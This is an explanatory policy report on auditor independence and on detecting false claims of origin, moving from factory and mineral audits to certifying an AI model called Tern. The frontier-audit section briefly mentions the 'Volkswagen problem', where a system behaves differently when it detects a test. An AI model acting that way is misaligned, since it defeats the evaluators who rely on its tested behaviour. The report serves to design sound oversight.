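*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had needed an audit every year. The factory hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But factories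 paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator selected 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

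1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

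Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees, so the bonuses added nothing to the total bill.

The engineers also checked some factories under the old system and found that auditors had greatly understated pollution. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 7 per cent of readings over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 per cent of readings.

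The new system cut those false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters. Those factories had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but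 in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and, very tentatively, that it brought benefits of $7,300. They introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They think the parts depend on one another, because higher pay alone would let auditors pocket the difference, and repeat measurements would do less good if factories could still choose a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect, although something else could have changed at the same time. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors.

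### Which factory auditors report more

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. The study compared different audits of the same supplier to see what affected how many violations were reported.

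| Feature of the audit | Effect on reported violations |
|---|---|
| Supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8 per cent fewer |
| A team member had audited the supplier before | 4 per cent fewer |
| Women and men on the team, instead of only men | 7 per cent more |
| Seven more training courses for the best-trained member | about one more violation |
| More auditors with graduate degrees | no clear effect |
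| Unannounced visit | no clear effect |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), an earlier summary of the research, recommends rotating and training auditors.

Nobody repeated these inspections, so a longer list of violations could mean that a team was more observant or just fussier. The researchers also did not randomly assign who paid. Even so, the effects of payment and familiarity are in the same direction as the results from Gujarat. Rotation probably isn't enough on its own, since Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors were inventing readings.

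### Breast implants and a dam

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades, passing off cheap industrial silicone as medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, had certified that the implants met safety rules. PIP closed in 2010, and thousands of women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

Courts have disagreed about what a certifier owes to people who never hired it. In a case over breast implants, a French court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeals court cleared it two years later, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The company maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the products,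 but had to act on evidence that something was wrong. In 2018 France's highest court overturned the 2015 judgment, Reuters reported.

TÜV Rheinland called the fraud "undetectable" in a statement quoted by Medical Xpress (2018). But in February 2021, appeal judges in Aix-en-Provence held that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed "the obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) reports that other appeals courts reached very different decisions that year, and that France's highest court issued four rulings in response. In two more rulings from 2024, summarised by Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, the court held that the certifier could be liable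 because surprise inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, could have exposed the defect.

The check that the judges in Aix described requires only purchase records and production figures, not a laboratory. An auditor can check Tern the same way, by comparing its data-centre bills with its training log.

TÜV SÜD, a separate German company, faces a more serious allegation. In September 2018 its Brazilian subsidiary declared that a dam holding the mining company Vale's waste near the town of Brumadinho was stable. The dam burst four months later, killing 270 people and two unborn babies. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, inspectors had found that the dam fell short of the required stability factor, which compares its strength with the load on it. They allegedly switched to a faulty calculation method that produced a pass instead of refusing to sign.

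TÜV SÜD has not accepted responsibility. About 1,400 claimants are seeking roughly €600 million from it in Munich, according to *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026), a notice from their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead. After the hearing, the judges announced that they would take expert evidence and had not yet decided on liability. *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), by the human rights group ECCHR, reports that criminal proceedings began in Brazil in February.

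If the allegation is true, the inspectors knew about the danger, so better instruments would not have helped. They would have found it harder to sign if somebody else had fixed the method and the pass mark beforehand. Tern's auditor should have to commit to its tests before seeing any results, and publish both sets of results if it later changes the method.

### Who audits AI developers

Outside scrutiny of AI developers is much newer than factory inspection. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, as of December 2025, only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety tests of the most capable models. Many worked for non-profits such as METR, which tests what models can do, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. Others worked for government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI. Philanthropy and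 payments from AI companies funded the private organisations.

Most testers could only send a model questions and read its answers, often for a few weeks or even days. Developers rarely, if ever, showed them training data. Developers negotiated a confidential contract with each tester, and could influence when the test took place and what the tester published. Developers mostly took part voluntarily, so a tester who published an embarrassing finding risked losing access to the next model. This could give a tester reason to be lenient even if a charity paid its salaries. Open-weight models are an exception. CAISI, for example, could download GLM-5.2 and test it without asking anyone.

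European rules are increasing demand for auditors. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to evaluation by independent outside assessors, if they can find qualified ones. Fortune (2026) reports that some people think the code and the AI Act imply a need for independent auditors.

Companies can already buy a certificate for their management of AI under a standard called ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, has published rules for the certifiers in ISO/IEC 42006. Under the final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025), certifiers may not advise their clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. Certifiers' staff must understand AI and the client's business, and certifiers need liability cover in proportion to their clients' revenue.

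These rules address auditors who review their own work, but the client can still choose and pay the certifier. The certificate covers a company's procedures, so a buyer also could not use it to check whether Tern descends from the stated Chinese model.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, and they propose four levels of assurance. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

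| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tests one system for a few weeks or months and relies heavily on the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | spends months on logs, compute records and staff interviews, and repeats some of the company's own tests | $1 million or more |
| 3 | has full access to models and records for several years, with someone other than the company paying | several million dollars a year |
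| 4 | adds surprise inspections, hardware attestation and separate audit teams to catch determined deception | several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for all developers of the most capable models, and level 2 soon for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. Level 4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China. Audits at this level would have to solve the "Volkswagen problem" (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), named after the carmaker whose diesel cars ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test.

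At level 1, the auditor would accept the Canadian firm's account of Tern's training, which is what buyers want checked. The useful checks for Tern are in level 2, where auditors see samples of the training logs and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers receive.

The proposal also includes disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. An American-style oversight board would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Governments would set these rules and private auditors would do most of the auditing, because Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology.

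Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and some of his co-authors work for organisations that perform them. They would benefit if governments adopted the plan. AVERI's own funding shows how hard it is to be independent in a small field. The Decoder reports that its donors include an AI insurance company and employees of leading AI developers.

### Why developers limit access

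Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they share with auditors. Weights and training methods are worth a great deal of money, and each person with access adds to the risk of a leak. A thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards. A detailed audit report could also explain how to misuse the model.

Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and prospective buyers. An auditor can work at the developer's office on a monitored computer, and different auditors can see different parts of the system. METR has read an unredacted version of an Anthropic safety document and said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic and the British institute have also tried running tests inside sealed hardware, but only on small systems outside commercial use.

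These replies deal fairly well with secrecy. Theft is harder to rule out, because an auditor with full access to the weights is a risk under any contract. Much of the audit of Tern avoids this risk, because Tern's base model is already public and the auditor can do the rest of the work in the Canadian firm's offices.

The shortage of experts is the hardest problem to solve. Brundage and colleagues admit that auditors could not immediately meet demand if every leading developer wanted the highest levels, though they think broad coverage at the lower levels is achievable. Rapid hiring would bring in beginners, and Short and colleagues found that less experienced and less trained teams reported fewer violations.

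### How large a penalty has to be

An honest auditor makes it more likely that a false claim comes to light, and this has a large effect on the penalty needed to deter one. For a company that cares only about money, cheating pays when:

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a developer could gain $10 million by hiding that its model was derived from a Chinese one, with a 5 per cent chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million ($10 million ÷ 0.05) for honesty to be more profitable on average. If the developer also forfeits the gain when caught, the penalty must still exceed $190 million.

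| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $200 million |
| 20 per cent | $50 million |
| 50 per cent | $20 million |

Very large fines often deter less than they seem to, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer has $30 million in assets, a $200 million fine deters it no more than a $30 million fine. Deterrence then requires a chance of detection above one in three. Judges may also hesitate to impose a ruinous fine, and a fine doesn't deter developers who don't expect to pay it.

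The same calculation applies to the auditor. Suppose leniency would keep a client worth $1 million in future fees, and a second laboratory rechecks one audit in five and always notices a false report. To be deterred, the auditor must stand to lose more than $5 million if caught. A large audit firm would lose more than that if it lost its accreditation, but a small one might not. Liability insurance helps victims recover their money, but it weakens the deterrent unless the insurer charges careless auditors more.

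Managers don't always know the odds of being caught or weigh them calmly, so the calculation gives only a rough estimate of the penalty needed. It does show why a government should usually spend money on detection before raising the maximum fine.

### Choosing an arrangement for Tern

The evidence for the possible remedies is very uneven.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, with pay from a common fund | a levy, and time for auditors to learn about new clients | strong for the Gujarat package as a whole |
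| Repeat checks by a second laboratory | the cost of the repeated work | part of the same package |
| Bonus for accuracy | little, if average pay stays the same | suggestive, from the second year in Gujarat |
| Regular change of auditor | repeated learning | small effect in factory audits; not enough in Gujarat |
| More training | courses and staff time | small effect in factory audits |
| Ban on advising audit clients | clients must buy advice elsewhere | sensible, but untested in these studies |
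| Liability of certifiers | insurance and years of litigation | PIP's victims won some compensation; effect on later audits unclear |
| Payment by insurers | higher premiums | very little so far |

The Gujarat package is the best starting point, although AI developers are quite different from textile factories. Canada, Germany and the United States could set up a common fund and accredit auditors for it. The Canadian firm would pay a fixed fee into the fund, which would choose an auditor at random from those with no recent ties to the firm. The firm could object to an auditor who also worked for a competitor but could not choose the replacement. A shared list of auditors would also make it harder for firms to seek out the most lenient country.

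The auditor should stay for about three years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and Tern's records would take a while to understand.

A government laboratory should repeat one audit in five, and the auditor should not know in advance which one. The laboratory should not compete for audit work, just as the engineering colleges that rechecked factories in Gujarat never worked as their auditors. If an audit costs $200,000 and a repeat costs the same, repeating one in five adds an average of $40,000 per audit. Repeat checks work better for models than for factory smoke, which changes from day to day, because both examiners can use the hash to confirm that they have the same file.

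The fund could withhold a tenth of the auditor's fee until a repeat check is no longer possible, and pay it only if any repeated results match the originals. This should apply to things that two laboratories can measure in the same way, such as rerun training segments or refusal rates. If it also covered opinions about the firm's management, auditors would start guessing what the second laboratory wanted to hear.

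A full level 2 audit could cost as much as the $1 million licence for Tern in the earlier example, so the auditor should check only the training records and test results that the certificate relies on. Random assignment needs enough qualified auditors, since a developer would soon know all of them if there were only three. Until more auditors qualify, government laboratories may have to do some of the first audits, with a laboratory in another of the three countries repeating the sample.

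Tern's certificate should name the auditor, state who paid, and list the sites and records the auditor saw. A German buyer could then see that nobody had inspected the training of the base model.

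## How false claims of origin get through

An honest auditor can still miss a fraud if the seller controls what the auditor can see. Sellers of ore, diamonds, honey, aircraft parts and grain have passed their goods off as something else in five main ways, and a dishonest developer could adapt each one to an AI model.

| What a seller of goods does | What a developer could do | The sign to look for |
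|---|---|---|
| brings tainted goods in at the first link | rename somebody else's base model | too little compute for training from scratch |
| mixes goods from several sources | train on answers from an undeclared teacher model | more training text than the declared sources supplied |
| ships goods through a third country | release the model through a foreign subsidiary | a publisher with no chips, engineers or logs |
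| forges a certificate or reuses a real one | attach a certificate to other weights | a hash that does not match, or an issuer with no record |
| sells ordinary goods as specially produced | make false claims about training data | more text used than the approved collection contains |

The Canadian firm has admitted the awkward parts of Tern's history, so the AI model examples below use an invented rival that starts from the same kind of base model but hides that fact.

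### Coltan from Rubaya

Coltan is the ore of tantalum, a metal used in the capacitors that store charge in phones and laptops. Mines around Rubaya in eastern Congo supply about 15 per cent of the world's tantalum, according to *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness. The rebel group M23, which Rwanda's army supports, captured the area at the end of April 2024.

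Witnesses told experts reporting to the United Nations (2024) that convoys of four or five vehicles, each able to carry up to five tonnes, took the ore out twice a week. The experts estimated the trade at about 120 tonnes a month. Full loads would have totalled 170 to 220 tonnes, so the experts evidently assumed lighter loads. M23 taxed the coltan at $7 a kilogram and collected at least $800,000 a month.

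Traders took the ore to Rwanda and mixed it with local production. Rwandan law requires exporters to trace their minerals, and many use ITSCI, an industry programme in which government officials fasten numbered tags to bags of ore. ITSCI had suspended tagging around Rubaya, but four traders told Global Witness that their smuggled coltan was tagged once it reached Rwanda. One said the exporting company's staff attached the tags in Kigali, the capital. Another said he could phone the mining authorities, who would bring as many tags as he needed.

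ITSCI (2026) replies that officials receive tags every two weeks, in numbers based on what each mine can plausibly produce, and that Global Witness has not identified any shipment that financed the conflict. It also says that it does not certify minerals and only gives companies information for their own due diligence. But a buyer who accepts a tag as proof of origin is still using it as a certificate.

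### Checking sales against output

An investigator can show that ore is in the wrong bags without catching a smuggler. Volume reconciliation compares the amount sold under a label with the most that the named source could have produced:

unexplained share = (amount sold − possible output) ÷ amount sold

Global Witness' *ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* (2022) applies this to seven mines near Nzibira, in another part of eastern Congo. In the first three months of 2021, officials tagged 82,859 kilograms of ore as coming from these mines. Government and industry officials estimated that the mines had produced 16,128 kilograms. The unexplained share is:

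(82,859 − 16,128) ÷ 82,859 ≈ 0.81

At one of the mines, Chembeke, the tagged amount was about 66 times the estimated output.

ITSCI (2022) objected that Global Witness had compared the tags of about 25 mines with the output of about seven. If so, legitimate ore from the other 18 could explain the difference. Global Witness answered that the government's records attribute all of this ore to the seven mines. The extra ore might have been harmless, but its labels would still have been false. A better objection is that the output figures are estimates, but even if the mines had produced twice as much as officials thought, 61 per cent of the tagged ore would remain unexplained.

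Reconciliation for a whole country is harder. ITSCI argued in 2025 that 120 smuggled tonnes a month would come to 1,440 a year, far more than the 12 per cent rise in the coltan exports it recorded in 2024. This comparison overstates the gap, because M23 held the mines for only eight months of 2024, so the expected figure is 960 tonnes. Global Witness also says smuggling was already heavy before then. If so, some of the 120 tonnes a month replaced earlier smuggled ore and would not show up as growth.

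ITSCI's records also leave out part of the trade. In 2025 it traced 2,038 tonnes of Rwandan coltan exports, while other countries reported importing 3,264 tonnes from Rwanda. ITSCI cites the gap of 1,226 tonnes as evidence that much of the trade goes through other systems. That explanation is reasonable, but it means nobody can reconcile Rwanda's exports using one scheme's records alone.

The calculation also fails if somebody inflates the output figure. Mining Weekly's *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at unprecedented levels, UN says* (2025) reports that, according to UN experts, Rwandan authorities inflated production figures to disguise smuggled ore. A government board had declared annual production of 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes of tin, tantalum and tungsten ores, but data from Rwanda's own statistics institute contradicted this. A Rwandan spokesperson responded that the country regulates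 its mining sector and has invested in it.

The smelters' auditors saw too little of the trade to notice false claims of origin. The eight smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan all passed the industry's main audit in 2024 and 2025, although Global Witness found evidence that at least four had probably processed ore from Rubaya. An auditor at one smelter usually doesn't know how much the same mine sold to the others. If a mine produces 8 tonnes and five smelters each buy 5 tonnes in its name, each purchase looks plausible, but the total is 25 tonnes, about three times what the mine produced. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, which runs the audits, rejects the claim that the audits can't ensure smelters are conflict-free. It says that ore can spend more than a year in a warehouse, so auditors may not have checked some of the shipments yet.

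Physical evidence could settle some of these arguments. Germany paid for a method of identifying ore by its chemistry, but Rwanda has questioned its reliability. An expert consulted by Global Witness said Rwanda had repeatedly refused to apply it. Global Witness also saw a laboratory result for a sample with a tantalum grade above 41 per cent, while Rwandan coltan typically has a much lower grade.

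### Doing the same for compute

Suppose the rival renames a Chinese base model and claims to have trained it from scratch. If the base is public, comparing the weights will probably expose the copy. If the base's developer never published it, the auditor has nothing to compare the rival's weights with, and the compute records become much more important.

The auditor first works out how much compute the claimed training would have needed. The rival says that its model uses 30 billion weights at a time and learned from 10 trillion tokens. At about six operations per weight per token, that is:

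6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The rival rented 1,000 chips. If each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they did 4 × 10¹⁷, and the training should have taken:

1.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days

The rival has bills and logs for 20 days. These account for 38 per cent of the training, which leaves 62 per cent unexplained.

The rival couldn't plausibly explain the gap by saying that its chips ran faster than the auditor assumed. To finish in 20 days, each chip would have needed to do about 1.04 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is above the theoretical maximum of the chips in Tern's example. The rival may have used more chips somewhere else, in which case it should have bills for them. It may have exaggerated the number of tokens to impress customers, or it may have started from somebody else's weights, which already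 included the missing work. The calculation doesn't show which explanation is right, but a gap of 62 per cent is a good reason to demand the first checkpoints. A gap of 10 or 20 per cent would mean little, because the useful speed of chips varies between training runs.

A determined copier could close the gap by reducing its claim to 3.8 trillion tokens, which 20 days would cover, so the auditor should also count the tokens in the training text. The copier could instead rent the chips for another 32 days and have them do useless work, but it would then have to rent as much compute as an honest developer. The extra days would cost about $1.5 million at $2 per chip per hour, and repeating random segments of the training would probably expose the useless work.

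The smelters' problem applies here too. A developer could show two auditors the same 20 days of bills, each for a different model, and both audits would balance. Auditors therefore need a shared register in which each hour of chip time counts towards only one model.

An ability that a model should not have can also expose a false claim of origin, as the ore sample's richness did. In 2024 students at Stanford University released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. The Chinese developers of a similar model, MiniCPM, found that Llama3-V could read ancient characters from bamboo strips held at Tsinghua University. The MiniCPM developers had scanned and labelled those characters themselves and had not published the data. The students apologised and withdrew their model. A developer can make copies of its model easier to identify by teaching the model some harmless facts that appear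 nowhere else.

### Parcels of mixed origin

Dealers in trading centres such as Dubai and Antwerp buy rough diamonds from many countries and sort them by size and quality. A Kimberley certificate has to name the country of origin only when all the stones in the parcel come from one country. Otherwise officials can mark it "mixed origin". The sorting has an honest commercial purpose, but it means a smuggled stone has to pass as legitimate only once. After it is mixed with stones from other countries, it can travel with a genuine certificate that doesn't name a country for anyone to check.

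In 2014 a UN panel estimated that smugglers had taken about 140,000 carats of diamonds out of the Central African Republic since the embargo began in 2013. In May 2014, Belgian officials stopped about 6,600 carats that arrived in Antwerp from Dubai with Kimberley certificates. The officials had a reason to look closely because the importer had links to one of the Central African Republic's main diamond buyers. Specialists found stones with features typical of that country's fields. Even if every stone was Central African, the shipment was less than 5 per cent of the estimated total.

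A developer can mix training text in the same way. Suppose the rival declares that an American model wrote all 10 billion tokens of its further training text, when 3 billion came from a Chinese model. If the rival shuffles the text, an auditor who samples it will find thousands of competent answers with no obvious author. Comparing weights won't help either, because the rival used the Chinese model's answers and none of its weights.

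The auditor can learn more from the invoices. If the American developer billed the rival for 7 billion tokens, the other 3 billion must have come from somewhere else. The rival might have run an open-weight model on its own chips, which produces no invoice, but the chips' logs should then record the work. A teacher model that only scored the rival's answers is the hardest to detect, because it wrote none of the text. The auditor would have to find it in the training program.

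The developer of the copied model may be the first to notice. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The accusation relied on Anthropic's own usage records, which an auditor of the Chinese models would not have had. If a model's output gives another model's name as its own, that is weak evidence of copying, because the web is full of text in which chatbots do this.

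### Honey through third countries

In 2001 the United States imposed duties on Chinese honey that could more than double its price. Large amounts of honey then began to arrive from other countries, mostly in Asia, and American beekeepers complained that some of these countries had too few hives to produce it. In 2010 prosecutors charged executives of Alfred L. Wolff, a German food trading company, and several other companies with importing more than $40 million worth of Chinese honey under false origins, which they said had avoided nearly $80 million in duties. Federal agents had searched Wolff's Chicago office in 2008, and the company's emails became important evidence.

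Refining Russian oil in India turned it into a new product, but this simpler trick changed only the honey's papers.

A Chinese developer could send a finished model to a subsidiary in Singapore, which would publish it as its own work. Owning a subsidiary is legal, and the subsidiary can truthfully say that it released the model, but its claim to have made the model is false. An auditor can ask who rented the chips, who wrote the training program, and which engineers can explain the decisions recorded in the logs. A subsidiary that rented no chips cannot account for any of the training compute from its own records. If the parent hands over its logs and checkpoints, the recorded compute will match what the model needed, so the auditor also has to check the names and dates. For example, logs from March suggest that another company trained the model if the subsidiary opened in June.

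If the parent has already published the model under its own name, comparing file hashes will expose the relabelling, unless the parent altered the weights before relabelling it.

### Forged papers for engine parts

Airlines need a signed document for each engine part they install, showing that an approved company made or checked it. AOG Technics, a small dealer in London, sold about 60,000 parts between 2019 and 2023, many of them with forged documents. In 2023 engineers at the Portuguese airline TAP thought a supposedly new part looked worn. They sent its document to Safran, the French engine maker named on it, and Safran found that it had not issued the document. More than 100 engines turned out to contain parts from AOG Technics. The dealer's founder later pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading.

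AOG's customers could have exposed the forgery years earlier by asking the supposed issuer. For a model, checking the digital signature does this automatically, so a cheat would not bother to forge one and would try one of these instead:

- **Attach a genuine certificate to different weights.** The buyer can catch this by computing the hash, provided that the certificate covers every file. A large model comes in dozens of files, and a small extra file, called an adapter, can change its behaviour while all the original hashes still match.
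- **Invent an issuer.** Anyone can create a pair of keys and sign a certificate as the "International Model Registry". The signature will be valid, so the buyer needs to get the list of approved issuers and their public keys from a government, not from the seller.
- **Keep using a certificate that the issuer has withdrawn.** The signature and the hash will both still match. Only a current list of withdrawn certificates will reveal the problem.

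A customer who uses a model only over the internet still needs spot checks or attested hardware, because the host could show a certificate for one model and run another.

### Organic grain from fields that were too small

Randy Constant, a Missouri grain dealer, ran the largest organic fraud prosecuted in the United States. According to *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Iowa, he sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain from 2010 to 2017 for at least $142 million, and over 90 per cent of it was falsely marketed as organic. In 2016 his sales equalled about 7 per cent of the comparable organic corn grown in the country and 8 per cent of the organic soybeans. A judge sentenced him in 2019 to more than ten years in prison.

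Constant told customers that the grain came from his certified fields, but he had sprayed some of those fields with forbidden chemicals and bought some of the grain from other growers. Modern Farmer's *The Inside Story of One of the Biggest Organic Farm Scams* (2020) calls his method "salting": inspectors saw a small working organic farm, and he later mixed its crop into far larger amounts of conventional grain.

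He did not need to forge a certificate, because an organic certificate was good for a year however much the farmer sold and did not have to state how many acres it covered. His corn sales for 2016 implied a yield of about 1,300 bushels an acre, roughly ten times a believable yield. A certifier who had both figures could have found this by dividing sales by acreage. Since March 2024, American rules have required organic inspectors to compare quantities in this way.

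A developer could deceive an auditor by presenting a licensed collection of text while training on something much larger. Random samples of the collection wouldn't reveal this, because they would all have valid contracts. The auditor should instead compare the collection's size with the amount of text used in training. If the collection has 1 trillion tokens, and the auditor estimates from the compute and logs that the model trained on 10 trillion, the developer either went through the collection ten times or used other text. Developers often reuse text a few times, but they would need to explain ten passes.

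A similar check works for text that people supposedly wrote to order. Suppose the rival says that 100 staff wrote its 1 billion tokens of example answers in a year. If each worked 1,600 hours and wrote 500 words an hour, they produced:

100 × 1,600 × 500 = 80 million words

That is about 107 million tokens, since three words usually make about four tokens. The claim is more than nine times too large, and a model probably wrote most of the answers. The payroll and file size alone would be enough to show this.

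### What outsiders noticed

People outside the inspection system had suspected Constant long before his arrest. In 2001 an Illinois grain buyer that tested every delivery turned away his company's soybeans because they were genetically modified, which organic soybeans can't be. A few years later an Iowa trader, puzzled by some paperwork, called Constant's business partner. The trader knew how much corn he had bought and the partner knew how many acres the company farmed in Missouri, so they realised during the call that the farms could not have grown that much.

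Roseboro (2021) recounts in *New Yorker magazine article cites The Organic & Non-GMO Report* that both men warned their certifiers and that the partner suggested an unannounced inspection. In 2007 a Nevada processor found genetically modified beans in another delivery, and one sample was 20 per cent genetically modified. Roseboro reported this in his trade magazine at the time. The state's certifier investigated without result, and the federal organic programme did nothing. The sales for which a court eventually convicted Constant began three years later.

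In a similar example from the coltan trade, Reuters journalists used customs records to show that Boss Mining, a Rwandan company that mines no coltan, had exported at least 150 tonnes in 2024. *Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says* (2025) puts this at 6.5 per cent of Rwanda's coltan exports that year. Novacore, a trading company, told Global Witness that it had visited Kigali to learn about Boss Mining's activities and "found no anomalies" in its export volumes. But smugglers told Global Witness that Boss Mining was among the exporters that bought coltan from Rubaya.

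These outsiders often had a piece of information the inspector lacked, such as a second set of sales figures or a test nobody had ordered. For AI models, people with such information include engineers who ran the training, data-centre staff who know what a customer rented, and developers who recognise their own model's mistakes. The user who found Kimi's name in Cursor's traffic was just a curious customer.

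Outsiders can also be wrong, and smugglers and rivals may have their own reasons to accuse someone. Upstage's accuser relied on a misleading measurement and had to apologise. ITSCI complained that Global Witness had based its 2022 report on 90 interviews, whereas ITSCI has 120 permanent field staff, though having more people doesn't make ITSCI right. A certifier should treat a warning as a reason to compare records, not as a finding.

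The scheme that certifies Tern could make such comparisons easier by publishing each certificate's hash, declared base model, total compute and number of training tokens. A rival or a former employee could then spot an impossible figure without seeing any trade secrets. The certifier should accept confidential warnings, check them within a fixed time, and publish the outcome. It should also pass each warning to the other countries' certifiers, because one of them may have the missing figures needed to check it.

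## Getting a certificate accepted in other countries

Canada can certify Tern, but it can't oblige a German buyer or an American agency to accept the certificate. Suppose a Canadian laboratory finds that Tern refuses 93 per cent of a set of requests to help with break-ins, and the pass mark is 90 per cent in Canada and 95 in Germany. The arrangement between the two countries then determines whether the firm can sell Tern in Germany.

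| Arrangement | What Germany accepts | Result for Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules | one pass mark, which both countries adopt | depends on the mark they agree on |
| Equivalence | Canada's rules, as good enough despite the difference | passes |
| Mutual recognition of test results | the Canadian measurement, judged by Germany's pass mark | fails, with no second test |
| Mutual recognition of approved bodies | a Canadian laboratory's decision under German rules | fails in Canada |

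Officials often use "mutual recognition" loosely. The European Medicines Agency defines a mutual recognition agreement as one in which two regulators recognise each other's assessments, inspections or reviews. That definition does not specify whose rules the inspectors apply, which determines whether Tern passes.

### Organic food and equivalent rules

Before June 2012, a farmer who wanted to sell organic food in both the United States and the EU needed two certificates, with two sets of fees and inspections. The two sides then began treating each other's organic rules as equivalent. Their experts had compared the rules and found one important difference, the use of antibiotics. Only the American rules let growers spray them on apple and pear trees against a bacterial disease, and only the European rules let farmers give them to sick animals. Each side therefore accepted the other's certificate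 but asked for an extra statement about antibiotics on the products concerned.

Governments could copy this for AI models. For example, Germany could accept all of Canada's rules on training records and ask separately for a test in German.

The EU has since moved away from equivalence. A 2018 law, in application since January 2022, changed the rules for private certifiers in countries without an organic agreement with the EU. These certifiers could once use standards similar in effect to the EU's, but since 2025 they have had to apply the EU's rules exactly. European farmers had complained of competing with imports grown under looser standards. The change has been hard on smallholders elsewhere, partly because groups of growers who share a certificate may now have at most 2,000 members. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that food produced under merely equivalent rules may not carry the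 EU's organic logo.

The 2018 law also set the EU's older recognition of national systems, including the American one, to expire on 31 December 2026. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending that recognition to 2036.

Officials judge two sets of rules to be equivalent at one moment, so they have to compare them again whenever either set changes significantly. AI rules change too quickly for this to work as it does for organic farming rules. For example, a finding that Canadian rules were equivalent to the General Services Administration's March draft would have been useless by October.

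### Relying on foreign drug inspectors

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that covered inspections of drug factories, but that part went unused for almost two decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first had to decide whether each European country's inspectors were as capable as its own, and it did not finish. Congress gave the FDA clearer authority in 2012. From 2014 the two sides observed each other's work, and in 2017 they agreed on a revised text.

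The FDA approved the inspectorates of eight European countries in November 2017 and those of all 28 EU members by July 2019. It can now rely on a French inspector's report about a French factory and send its own staff to countries such as India and China instead. European importers no longer have to retest each batch of medicine from the United States if the manufacturer tested it there. Both sides can still inspect any factory themselves.

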